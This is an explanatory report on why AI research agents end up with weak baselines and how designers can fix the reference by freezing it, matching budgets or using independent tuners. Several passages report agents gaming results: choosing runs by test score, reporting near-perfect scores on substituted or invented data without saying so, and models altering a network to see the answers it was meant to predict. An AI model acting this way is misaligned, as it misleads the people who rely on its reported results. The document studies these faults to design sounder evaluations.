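One way to avoid these problems is to choose the baseline for the agent. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) modelled their system on a new student whose supervisor hands over a paper to improve on. People pick the paper and get its code running. A language model then lists the paper's limitations and proposes an idea, which a coding agent implements. The agent then keeps modifying the code, for up to 50 rounds, until its score passes the baseline's. A final stage removes parts of the method to find out which ones matter.

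Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that one might want the agent to select and reproduce a baseline by itself. They call this premature, because agents still had limited success at reproducing published results.

With this arrangement the agent has little opportunity to under-tune the baseline. The three baselines were the subjects of papers in leading conferences and journals, so their authors had good reason to tune them well. But the stopping rule creates a different problem. Suppose the agent's modifications make no real difference, so that every attempt draws its score from the same bell curve as the baseline. If the baseline's score is the best of n runs, then

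chance that at least one of 50 attempts beats it = 50 / (50 + n)

In the toy model, a method no better than the baseline has a 98% chance of passing it if the baseline was run once, 91% if the baseline is the best of five runs, and 50% if it is the best of 50. Passing the baseline is therefore weak evidence of a better method unless the baseline was tuned with a search of similar length.

Real attempts differ from this in two ways. Many modifications make a program worse, which lowers the chance of a lucky win, while building on the best attempt so far raises it. A fresh test set would show whether a particular gain was luck, but not whether the new method beats the best current one, because the agent's target is a single paper. One of the three papers dated from 2023, and a system could beat it in 2025 while falling well behind methods published since.

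### Choosing datasets and choosing runs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make the choices behind a paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. Each system has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

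To find out whether the systems pick easy tests, the researchers built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. They gave the datasets meaningless names, shuffled them for every run, and attached a supposed best published score to each, with higher scores for easier datasets. Each system had to choose four datasets. The researchers ran each system up to this choice 1,000 times with the published scores and 1,000 times without them.

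Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and this hardly changed without the published scores. The AI Scientist v2 often failed to name any dataset, but when it named some, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the published scores, that fell to 18%, about what random choice would give.

The AI Scientist v2's preference for easy datasets would be a poor strategy for beating a baseline by a large margin. If the best published score is 95%, a new method can gain at most five points, whereas a score of 60% leaves room for 40. An easy dataset does make the accuracy in the paper look high. Both systems also chose their datasets before running any experiments, so they couldn't have been picking ones on which their own method had already done well.

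The other main test concerned which of several runs a system reports. In both systems, a language model judges the finished runs and selects one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues picked five runs from each of 20 projects, choosing runs that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best run on validation data had the worst test score, and had each system choose again. They repeated every choice ten times, for 200 trials per condition.

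| Run the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the run with the worst validation score about half the time, because the reversal had given that run the best test score. The reversal would have made no difference if the systems had ignored test scores. Validation and test scores rarely conflict this badly, so the experiment exaggerates how much choosing runs by test score would inflate a real result. Choosing this way still makes the comparison uneven, because the new method gets the best of several test scores while the baseline has one fixed score.

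A third test accidentally revealed a more serious fault. To check whether the systems would look at the test answers, Luo and colleagues randomly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a method that didn't use the test answers could score only about 80% or 70%. They presented those ceilings as the best published scores. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs.

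In these runs the agent had used a sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. The apparent lead of 20 to 30 points came from comparing a score on one dataset with a reference score for another, not from peeking. The comparison was therefore worthless, even though nobody had weakened the baseline.

Reading the finished papers would be a poor way to catch such faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects contained each of four faults: unsuitable datasets, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection after the fact. For each fault, half of the projects had it and half did not. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. For selection after the fact, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. Even with all the files, it wrongly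 flagged 30% of the sound projects.

These figures come from one 2025 language model, and the researchers planted some of the faults by editing code and logs. None of the four faults was a weak baseline. Logs should show when a baseline got too few tuning runs, but they would help less with the data-cleaning paper, because an agent's logs contain nothing about a rival method it never came across.

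### Two papers graded by experts on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate GPU budget. Researchers who had written the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

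The reviewers mainly criticized poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, a lack of novelty, and writing that was very hard to follow. Both reviews also included lesser points about baselines.

One agent had to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because its incoming data has changed. It tried several signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion a huge leap. The agent also proposed a simple test based on the model's confidence, and reported that the test beat two published detectors, Detectron and D3M, on artificially altered data. Nguyen considered the test largely a copy of earlier work, and asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M when the original code was public. An error in that version could have produced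 the win. The agent's last automated review had already included a similar objection, that beating one's own reimplementations is weaker evidence than beating the released code.

The other agent gave its baseline a much fairer test. It was studying how to control a language model's personality traits by changing the model's weights. After an automated reviewer rejected its first draft, it ran stronger experiments, including one that gave a rival steering method the same training budget. That experiment overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported the result. The human reviewer, David Africa, then asked what the weight-based approach was good for if it was no better in a matched comparison. The question is fair, but it also shows that running a strong baseline can make a researcher's own method look less useful.

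Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two papers, and the agents knew that reviewers would assess the papers against a conference's standards.

### Inability, imitation or a preference for good results

Agents may use weak baselines for at least three reasons. They may be unable to find the best competing method or get it working. They may imitate human papers, which often use familiar old baselines. Or they may favour comparisons that make their own method look good. The reason matters when designing a reward, because more capable models should overcome the first problem but not necessarily the third.

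Inability probably explains some of the omissions. The agent that left out ShapleyPipe, for example, may never have found it. But the agents in the 117-paper study often discussed newer methods and still didn't run them. Lack of computing power is an unlikely reason. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on eight of the topics with eight much faster GPUs, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent less than half of their model budget and handled nearly all the engineering without help. They could probably have run D3M's public code, but they may have lacked the judgement to see which comparisons mattered.

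Agents may be imitating human authors when they discuss recent methods but compare against older ones. Imitation might also explain why The AI Scientist v2 favored datasets with high published scores. But these studies didn't check whether agents choose the same baselines as human authors working on the same topics, so this explanation is a guess.

The strongest evidence that research agents prefer good results comes from how they choose which run to report. When Luo and colleagues reversed only the test scores, the choices changed, so the scores must have caused the change. The developers are partly responsible, because they gave the selection step access to those scores. Similarly, Jr. AI Scientist's developers told it to continue until it beat the baseline.

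There is no comparable evidence that agents weaken baselines in order to win. The agent that overturned its own main claim did the opposite. Nine of the 117 papers have titles that mention a negative result or study. A wish to win would be an unlikely reason for any outdated baselines in those nine, but Zhang and colleagues don't report their baselines separately.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give an agent two existing methods, label one as its own proposal and the other as the baseline, swap the labels in half of the runs, and count the tuning runs each method gets. If one method is harder for the agent to use, that method should get less tuning under either label. If the agent neglects whichever method is called the baseline, it is either copying human habits or trying to win. To tell those two apart, the researchers could vary whether the instructions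 ask for an improvement or just for an accurate comparison. An agent that is trying to win should tune the baseline better when the instructions ask only for an accurate comparison.

It's also unclear whether human papers have better baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared agents' papers with 200 human submissions to a leading conference, but they used an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, and the human submissions averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. The automated reviewer distinguishes poorly between good and bad papers. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart. Nobody inspected the code or baselines of the human papers. Some fields of human research have high rates of weak baselines, such as the 79% in fluid simulation,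 but those rates are based on different criteria and can't be compared with the rates for agents' papers.

Kirgis and colleagues provide a small comparison between two original papers and agents' papers on the same questions. The original papers had 69 and 52 references, while the agents' papers had 36 and 16. This suggests that the agents engaged with less of the competing work, but reference counts are only a rough guide to the quality of their baselines, because an author can cite a competing method without running it.

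## Fixing the reference before the agent starts

Whatever leads agents to use weak baselines, a designer can remove that choice by measuring the baseline before the agent starts. This frozen reference is a score or program that the agent has to beat and cannot change. The agent then gains nothing by neglecting the baseline, although the designer could still set a weak one.

### How to set the reference

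Suppose a designer wants to reward an agent for improving on the team's image classifier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the best existing method for the job, which may mean trying several.
2. Tune it on the validation photographs, with as many runs as the agent will have.
3. Train the tuned classifier on the agent's hardware and for the same length of time as the agent's submissions. Do this several times and average the scores.
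4. Store the code, the settings and the score where the agent can't alter them.
5. When the agent has finished, retrain its submission from scratch. Score it on the held-out test set, along with the reference.

Training time can decide which method wins. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with recipes that give different layers different learning rates. On one image classifier, the layered recipe was 8.9 points ahead after one pass through the data and 0.7 points behind after 100. Scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across fifteen runs of one unchanged configuration. If the designer runs the reference only once, the chance error in that run affects every margin the agent earns.

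The agent can usually read the reference code, since it often starts from it, but the scoring program needs protection. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* reports that, during development, models several times changed a network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then froze the evaluation settings and wrote a scoring function that reveals only one word at a time. Retraining the network from scratch also prevents the agent from handing in one that it trained for longer than the rules allow.

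### What three benchmarks use as the reference

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research tasks, fixes both ends of its scoring scale in advance. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. One task is to speed up a script that trains a language model. The raw score is the logarithm of the running time, according to the instructions BlueDot quotes in its replication of o3's cheating. The score counts only if the trained model's weights stay close to those of a reference model.

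Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, gives a result on this task. The model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, and the expert's solution took 94. Google DeepMind calls this double the human score, which is the ratio of the two times. On a logarithmic scale from the starting code to the expert's solution, it comes to

(log 300 − log 47) / (log 300 − log 94) = 1.60

and in plain seconds saved it would be 253/206, or 1.23. All three figures describe the same script and the same frozen reference.

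Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 across the tasks, compared with 1.04 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company tested the earlier model on five tasks, leaving out two that need internet access, and allowed 16 two-hour attempts at each. It counted the best attempt on four tasks and the average on the fifth, where the agent can't see its score. Picking the best of 16 attempts gives the agent an advantage over a single expert solution. That advantage can't explain a script that runs in half the expert's time, but it could easily matter for an average of 1.04. High scores also need to be checked for cheating, which METR has found on its own tasks.

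In ResearchGym, the reference comes from a published paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues started from 1,387 papers at leading 2025 conferences. A language model and some filters cut these to 90, and the researchers chose five by hand. For each paper, they kept the data, scoring scripts and baseline programs, and removed every trace of the paper's own method. The agent has to beat the baselines, and the removed method's score is a softer upper target. The researchers also put each removed method back and confirmed that it came close to its published score in their environment, so they know the upper target is reachable there.

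An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 attempts, by 11.5%, and finished only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In one run on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it beat the paper's own method. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer agents may well do better. The design has two weaknesses as a basis for rewards. The agent can call the scoring script while it works, so it can choose its final version using the same score it is judged by. The baselines also come from researchers proposing a rival method, and the re-tests in earlier sections showed that such researchers often under-tune baselines.

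*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the procedure above more closely. The researchers froze ten research repositories, each containing code that trains or modifies a model. The agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training algorithm, with unlimited use of a quick approximate test, and submits only source code. The researchers run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to. They run and score the repository's original code with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator. On some tasks, the quick test draws on the same collection of data as the final evaluation, so the agent may have seen some of the examples, though never its final score.

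Their scale has three fixed points. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. If u, b and o are the raw results at those three points, then a submission with result x scores

0.1 × (x − u) / (b − u), if x is no better than b

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (o − b), if x is better than b

One task is to remove weights from a language model while trying to keep its predictions good. The measure is perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every word perfectly and rises as predictions get worse. The original code reaches 53.4. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm of perplexity for this task, so a submission that lowers perplexity to 16.2 lowers the logarithm from 3.98 to 2.79, where 0 is perfect. This covers 30% of the distance to perfect and earns a score of 0.37. Without the logarithm, the same improvement would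 cover 71% of the distance.

Six systems made 290 attempts and scored 0.166 on average. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent's final version of the repository was worse than the one it started with. These low scores don't show that a human expert would do better, because the study had no human competitors and nobody knows how close to perfect any method can get on these tasks.

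*MLS-Bench* (2026) scores the best human-designed baselines on the same scale as the agents. The baselines averaged 42.6, against 28.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap ranged from about 3 points in one research area to almost 29 in another. The best baseline on each measure normally scores 50, but the human average is lower, partly because different baselines win on different measures. A designer who requires an agent to beat the best baseline on every measure at once may therefore be asking for more than any single existing method can achieve.

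### A reward with no baseline in it

A designer can also leave the baseline out of the reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* did this when it trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to propose research ideas. On one task, the ideas had to improve an algorithm that teaches a small language model to solve maths problems, and the reward was the small model's accuracy on validation problems. On the other, the ideas had to improve the code that trains a small language model from scratch, and the reward was 1 divided by the loss, a measure of prediction error, after 25 minutes of training. On both tasks, an idea whose code failed received a reward of 0.

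The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training on the maths task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the other. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. At the end, the average idea still scored lower than the unmodified code would have (0.48 on the maths task and about 0.31 on the other), partly because the averages include zeros for failed ideas.

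The model had learned to favour safe ideas. In the first round of the second task, 51 of its 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either swapping one kind of normalisation layer for another or averaging the network's weights over training. By the last round, 119 of the 128 were. Its reasoning also got shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had been more likely to fail, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning.

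Subtracting a frozen reference from these rewards would not have helped, because the researchers used group-relative training, where subtracting the same constant from every reward changes nothing. It could have done harm if failed ideas had still earned 0. On the maths task, an idea that reached 45% would have earned −3 points for falling short of the baseline, so training would have rewarded it less than an idea that crashed.

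A reference affects this kind of training only if it changes the shape of the reward. For example, the designer could give zero reward to any result below the baseline, so that a safe idea is rewarded only if it improves on the baseline. But when no idea in a group beats the baseline, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from that round. Chi and colleagues rejected a pass-or-fail score for this reason, since they expect people to use benchmarks like theirs for training.

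Chi and colleagues' own scale still gives partial credit below the baseline, but it is much steeper above it. Suppose the scale runs from 0% to 100% accuracy and the original code gets 50%, which earns 0.10. A submission that gets 40% earns 0.08, and one that gets 60% earns 0.28. An agent with an even chance of either outcome earns 0.18 on average, which is more than it would earn by leaving the code alone. This rewards bold attempts, which might counteract the drift towards safe ideas. But an agent can also average well above 0.10 even if it doesn't usually improve the code. Chi and colleagues used the scale to test agents, not to train them, so its effect on training is still a guess.

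### What extra tuning earns against a frozen reference

Freezing the reference stops the agent from lowering the baseline, but the agent can still tune its own method more than the designer tuned the baseline. In the toy model, suppose the designer tunes the baseline with about 30 runs, reaches a score of 79, and freezes it there. As before, assume the agent's new method is no better than the old one.

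| Agent's runs | Expected best score | Margin over the frozen 79 | Chance of beating 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.3 | −1.7 | 11% |
| 10 | 78.1 | −0.9 | 21% |
| 30 | 79.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 50 | 79.5 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 100 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 90% |

When the agent ran both sides, it could earn about 4.5 points from 50 runs by giving 49 of them to its own method. With the reference fixed in advance, any run it spends on the baseline is wasted, and the most it can expect from all 50 is about 0.5 points. But the agent still beats the reference about two times in three with a method that is no better than the baseline. If the reward treats every shortfall as zero, the average rises to about 0.65, because searches that fall short no longer pull it down.

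Something like this probably happened in AI4AI-Bench. Agents changed the code in 263 of the 290 attempts, but in 141 of those they left the way the model learns untouched and adjusted only hyperparameters, training length, model capacity or which checkpoints to save. These submissions still averaged 0.126, slightly above the 0.1 for the original code. The steeper scale above the baseline accounts for some of that difference, but ordinary tuning may account for some too, because Chi and colleagues ran the original code with the settings it came with, which nobody had retuned for a 12-hour run on this hardware. They call their comparison the strictest available and point out that a baseline they measured themselves can't have been tuned for some other evaluation, but the settings that came with the code may have been.

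The remedy is a control that gives the old method the same budget as the new one. If the agent gets 50 runs, the old method also gets 50, with the same data, compute and kind of search. Both then have an expected best score of 79.5, so the expected margin is zero. The agent's budget has to include every run it made, including those for ideas it abandoned. If the agent can change the training length or network size, the search for the control should cover those settings too.

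Running a control need not double the compute used to train an agent. The designer knows the budget in advance, so one control can serve as the frozen reference for thousands of attempts at the same task. The designer would need to rerun it if the agent's budget grew. The best score from one search of 50 runs also depends partly on luck. It typically lands within a point or so of 79.5, so the designer should repeat the search a few times and average the best scores. Even then, a method that is only as good as the baseline will beat that average about half the time, so a single small win is weak evidence.

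The 122 submissions in AI4AI-Bench that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. The 141 that didn't are a rough substitute for a same-budget control, since those agents had the same four hours but kept the old algorithm. Measured against them, the new algorithms gained 0.100 instead of 0.126. But the agents chose which kind of change to make, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, systems set to reason for longer changed the learning procedure far more often, and longer reasoning may improve the rest of the work too.

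### Weak references and old ones

A frozen reference that was weak from the start stays weak for every attempt. The baselines in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* seem to have been weak from the start. The paper describes a search in which language models repeatedly built on the best ideas so far. On the maths task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. A language-model judge classified the winning idea as hyperparameter tuning, which in this paper meant that it could be implemented with the existing configuration options. The best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task reached 68.8%. Against that reference, the search's gain would have been 0.6 points instead of 21.4.

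On the other task, the baseline took 35.9 minutes to train a small language model to a set standard, and the search found a recipe that took 19.7. By December 2025, people competing on a public leaderboard had cut the time to under 2.1 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the search optimized for the lowest loss in 25 minutes, not the shortest time. Still, a speedup of 1.8 times looks much less impressive when the best known solution is 17 times as fast as the baseline.

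Vysyaraju and colleagues found a weak reference in their own work. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, a layered recipe beat their ordinary control by 3.4 points. After they tuned the control, which included switching its optimizer, the recipe was 2.37 points behind. On two other networks, the recipes were less than half a point behind their tuned controls, a gap the researchers considered too small to matter under a limit they had set in advance. An agent rewarded for beating the untuned ConvNeXt control would have earned 3.4 points for a recipe that was worse than well-tuned ordinary training.

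Even a strong reference can become too easy to beat as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the share of each model's runs marked as successes in METR's logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, succeeded in 3% of its runs, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 97%, though GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month as Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 25%. For the strongest models, a reward based on success or failure would be the same for nearly every attempt. Beating the expert's solution would no longer be notable, but a score that keeps rising past it would still distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

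The designer can replace an old reference with a stronger one, but this breaks the comparison with earlier results. If the reference moves from 79 to 81, a method that scores 80 goes from one point above it to one point below. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the upper reference also rose over time, but scores can go past the ends of the scale, so a model that beats the current target still gets credit for the excess. A designer who has kept the raw scores can recalculate the old margins against the new reference. If the test itself has changed, the designer has to rerun the old submissions, which is a good reason to store their code.

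### References measured elsewhere

Measuring a reference takes time and computing, so designers may prefer to look one up. Vysyaraju and colleagues tested how well this works. They used a language model to write new training recipes for 25 image classifiers, and selected promising recipes by comparing their results with accuracies listed in a public model collection. They then retrained 19 of the classifiers with ordinary recipes, using the same procedure as for the new recipes.

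An apparent gain of 9.0 points over the stored scores became a loss of 3.9 points against the retrained classifiers. The stored accuracies were on average 12.8 points too low for the four classifiers that the search had selected, but differed from the fresh accuracies by only 1.4 points on average for the 13 it had not selected.

The search had, in effect, selected for bad references. Suppose that none of 25 new recipes has any effect, but each stored score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some recipes will look good only because the stored score is too low. The four with the largest apparent gains will average a false gain of about 7 points. An agent that can choose which models or datasets to work on will also select for bad references if it pursues the largest margin, even if it never changes a baseline.

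Vysyaraju and colleagues also fitted a formula for converting one kind of gain into the other. In percentage points, it is

gain over retrained baseline = 0.214 × gain over stored baseline − 1.9

The researchers summarise this as about one fifth of a stored gain surviving, but because of the subtraction, a recipe needs an apparent gain of almost 9 points before any real advantage can be expected. The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.43 across 19 classifiers, and they warn that the factor comes from a single protocol and needs recalibrating elsewhere.

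Stored scores are still good enough for ranking several recipes for the same classifier, because an error in the stored score shifts all their margins equally. They are also good enough for group-relative training on a single task, where a constant error cancels out. The error does matter if the designer rewards gains across many tasks or uses the margin to decide whether to adopt a new method.

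## Having a separate party tune the baseline

A frozen reference works best when the designer knows in advance what the agent will work on. If the agent chooses its own problem, there may be no reference yet, or only a stored score that is too low. The designer can instead have an independent party, either a person or a second agent, tune the baseline as well as possible after the research agent has chosen it.

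### Opposite rewards

Suppose the research agent builds a new image classifier and compares it with the team's old one. The agent works only on the new classifier and the tuner only on the old one. Let N be the new classifier's score, B₀ the old one's score before the tuner starts, and B its score afterwards. The rewards are

research agent: N − B

tuner: B − B₀

The agent can no longer gain by neglecting the old classifier, because somebody else earns a point for every point of neglect they repair.

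In the toy model, comparing 100 runs of a new method with five runs of an equally good baseline gave a false gain of 2.7 points. A tuner with 100 runs raises the baseline from 77.3 to about 80 and receives those 2.7 points as its reward, so the agent's average reward is zero. The table also shows the results when each run of the new method scores two points higher.

| Tuner's runs | Expected baseline | Agent's margin, equal method | Agent's margin, method 2 points better |
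|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 79.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 81.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 82.7 | −2.7 | −0.7 |

When the designer uses this reward for training, all attempts at the same problem should share one tuned baseline. The best of 100 runs varies by about 0.9 points from one search to the next. If four attempts produce equally good methods but each is compared with a separately tuned baseline, their rewards differ only by chance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those differences as large as real differences in quality would be.

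When all attempts in a group work on the same problem and share a baseline, group-relative training cancels out the effect of tuning that baseline, just as it cancels out a frozen reference. Tuning affects what the agent learns mainly when attempts choose different problems or baselines. In that case, the agent can't gain by picking a problem with a weak published baseline, because the tuner will strengthen that baseline.

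### Budgets, boundaries and stopping

As with a frozen reference, both sides should get the same budget and hardware, or the designer should state the difference next to the result. Chi and colleagues argue that matched conditions in their own benchmark let readers credit a win to the agent's change rather than its resources. Giving the tuner a bigger budget can hide a real improvement. In the table, a tuner with 10,000 runs beats a method that is truly better. The toy model exaggerates this effect because real methods have a performance ceiling, but extra tuning still favors the baseline.

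The designer also has to decide what still counts as the old method. A tuner who earns points for a higher baseline could copy the agent's invention into it, which would reduce the margin to zero however good the invention was. But if the tuner may change only the learning rate, the baseline may stay weak. Changing hyperparameters alone can also make one method behave like another, as when Adam with a large epsilon behaves much like SGD with momentum. The designer should therefore list the permitted settings and code changes before either side starts, and keep the agent's method hidden from the tuner. One reasonable rule is to allow any improvement to the old method that somebody had already published.

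Both sides choose their settings on validation data, and the designer scores each final choice once on a held-out test set.

Finally, neither side should learn the other's score until both have finished. Suppose the tuner knows the best score from 100 runs of an equally good method and can make up to 900 runs to beat it. It will succeed 90% of the time (900/1,000). An agent gains the same kind of advantage when it keeps modifying its code until it passes the baseline. A tuner can reasonably stop early if its own scores have levelled off, but not because it has pulled ahead.

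### How AlgoPerf tunes optimizers

Optimizer research has a human version of this arrangement. The inventor of a new optimizer normally tunes both it and the baseline, AdamW, but in AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, the organisers run the tuning for everybody. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes the first round. Optimizers competed on eight training tasks, such as translation and speech recognition, to reach a set validation score as fast as possible on identical hardware.

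In the main track, each team submitted either a range of settings or a list of five settings, to be used for all eight tasks. For each task, the organisers tried five settings and kept the fastest run. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median. In the other track, a submission had to do any tuning itself as part of the timed run, and the time limit was three times as long.

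A team could therefore choose where to search, but not how many runs its method got or which of them to report. Each entry's search range also came from people who wanted that entry to win. This addresses the problem of an agent giving a competing method as many runs as its own, but in a useless range. The organisers supplied the baseline, a relative of AdamW called NadamW, and tuned it separately for each track.

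Five submissions beat the baseline in the main track. The winner, a matrix-based optimizer called Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average. In the self-tuning track only one submission, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat the baseline, by about 8%. These averages are rough because they count a missed target as reached just after the time limit. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore rely more on a score that penalises failures properly.

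The organisers took precautions against overfitting and self-interest. Once the submissions were final, they created altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different activation function. A submission that failed on an altered version lost its score on the original. This rule hardly changed the ranking, but it may have discouraged teams from fitting their settings to the known tasks. According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, the organisation, which runs the competition, barred the working group's chairs and their employers from winning prize money. It also paid a prize only if a second submission, from people with no ties to the chairs, also beat the baseline.

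The target for ResNet-50, an image classifier, turned out to be extremely hard, and only one submission in the main track reliably reached it. For each task, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the paper that proposed the competition, reports 20 reruns of the best optimizer and settings from its target-setting search. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the original search ranges suited this much-studied network unusually well. A tuner with years of experience on one problem can set a target that a good general method won't reach.

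### An old method under a new name

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round, in which 13 submissions each had to use one set of hyperparameters on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, and AdEMAMix came second.

The runner-up used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in over a warm-up period. The entry set the warm-up to 500,000 steps, but the tasks were only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps long. The slow average was barely phased in, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, which scaled the warm-up to each task and so did use the slow average, came twelfth.

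Anyone who read only the methods' names would have credited the new method with the old one's success. A designer can catch this by removing the new component and rerunning the submission. If the score stays the same, the gain came from tuning.

The second round also showed that equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal budgets. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations each of NadamW, Muon and two other optimizers. Their score is the time limit divided by the time an optimizer needs to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better.

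| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all nine tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

NadamW is slightly ahead if one configuration has to serve every task, and Muon is far ahead if the tuner can choose a different one for each task. The exact values are uncertain because some of the times are projections from unfinished runs, and the researchers picked the best configurations on the same runs they scored. But an agent that adjusts its method to each dataset would have a large advantage over a tuner that has to find one setting for all of them, even if each had 100 runs.

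### JumpStart's shared baselines

Tuning a baseline takes a lot of compute, so it helps if many researchers can use the result. Omi and colleagues re-tested offline learning algorithms and found that the ranking of BCQ and IQL reversed. They have released their tuned baselines as a collection called JumpStart, which contains 162,864 trained policies (programs that choose a robot's or game character's actions) from ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Training them took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per policy. The release includes the settings and score of every policy, and other researchers can add their own results.

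Omi and colleagues also checked whether their search ranges were too narrow. If better settings lay outside a range, the best runs should cluster near its edge. They compared how often the top 10% of runs and the full set of runs had at least one setting within 5% of an edge. The median difference across the algorithms was only 0.1 percentage points, so wider ranges would probably not have helped much. Any tuner could report the same check without doing more runs.

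A researcher who borrows these baselines still has to match the tuning budget. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset got about 200 runs, so a new method with 20 runs would be at a disadvantage. Because the collection includes individual scores, the researcher can estimate what the baseline would have reached with 20 runs. However, the expected-best formula works only for runs from random search, and Omi and colleagues also used a guided search that learns from earlier results.

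The baselines are also specific to their datasets. Most of the data comes from Minari, the maintained successor to the older D4RL collection, and Minari's datasets aren't identical to D4RL's. Comparing a new method's D4RL score with a JumpStart baseline would bring back the mismatch that the tuning was supposed to remove.

### Baselines written by a language model

Large human efforts like these can't cover every problem an agent might choose. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could build strong baselines on demand. Its 36 prediction tasks came from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had proposed a deep-learning method for a scientific problem, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves or where a drug binds to a protein.

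For each task, Claude Opus 5 had to write one script, run it once and submit its predictions. The script had 30 minutes, four processor cores and no graphics processor, and it couldn't use pretrained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task. They measured each result by its "simple baseline strength":

strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published deep-learning method − trivial predictor)

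The trivial predictor gives a constant answer or follows a fixed rule. In a task about proteins that separate into droplets, it scores 0.5 and the published method scores 0.774. An automatic baseline that scored 0.76 would gain 0.26 over the trivial predictor, compared with the published method's 0.274, so its strength would be 0.26/0.274, or 0.95.

Of the 180 attempts, 157 produced predictions the researchers could score. The other 23 ended with a script error, nearly always an ordinary bug. The median strength across tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method.

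A baseline with a strength of 95% can still be much worse than the published method. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the published method's is 0.254. A baseline with three times the published error would have a strength of 95%, because the trivial predictor is so bad. The 12 matched tasks are therefore stronger evidence than the median strength. Some comparisons are also inexact. Sixteen of the 36 studies tested on several splits of the data. For 13 of those, the published score is a single number, sometimes an average over the splits, while the automatic baseline used only one split.

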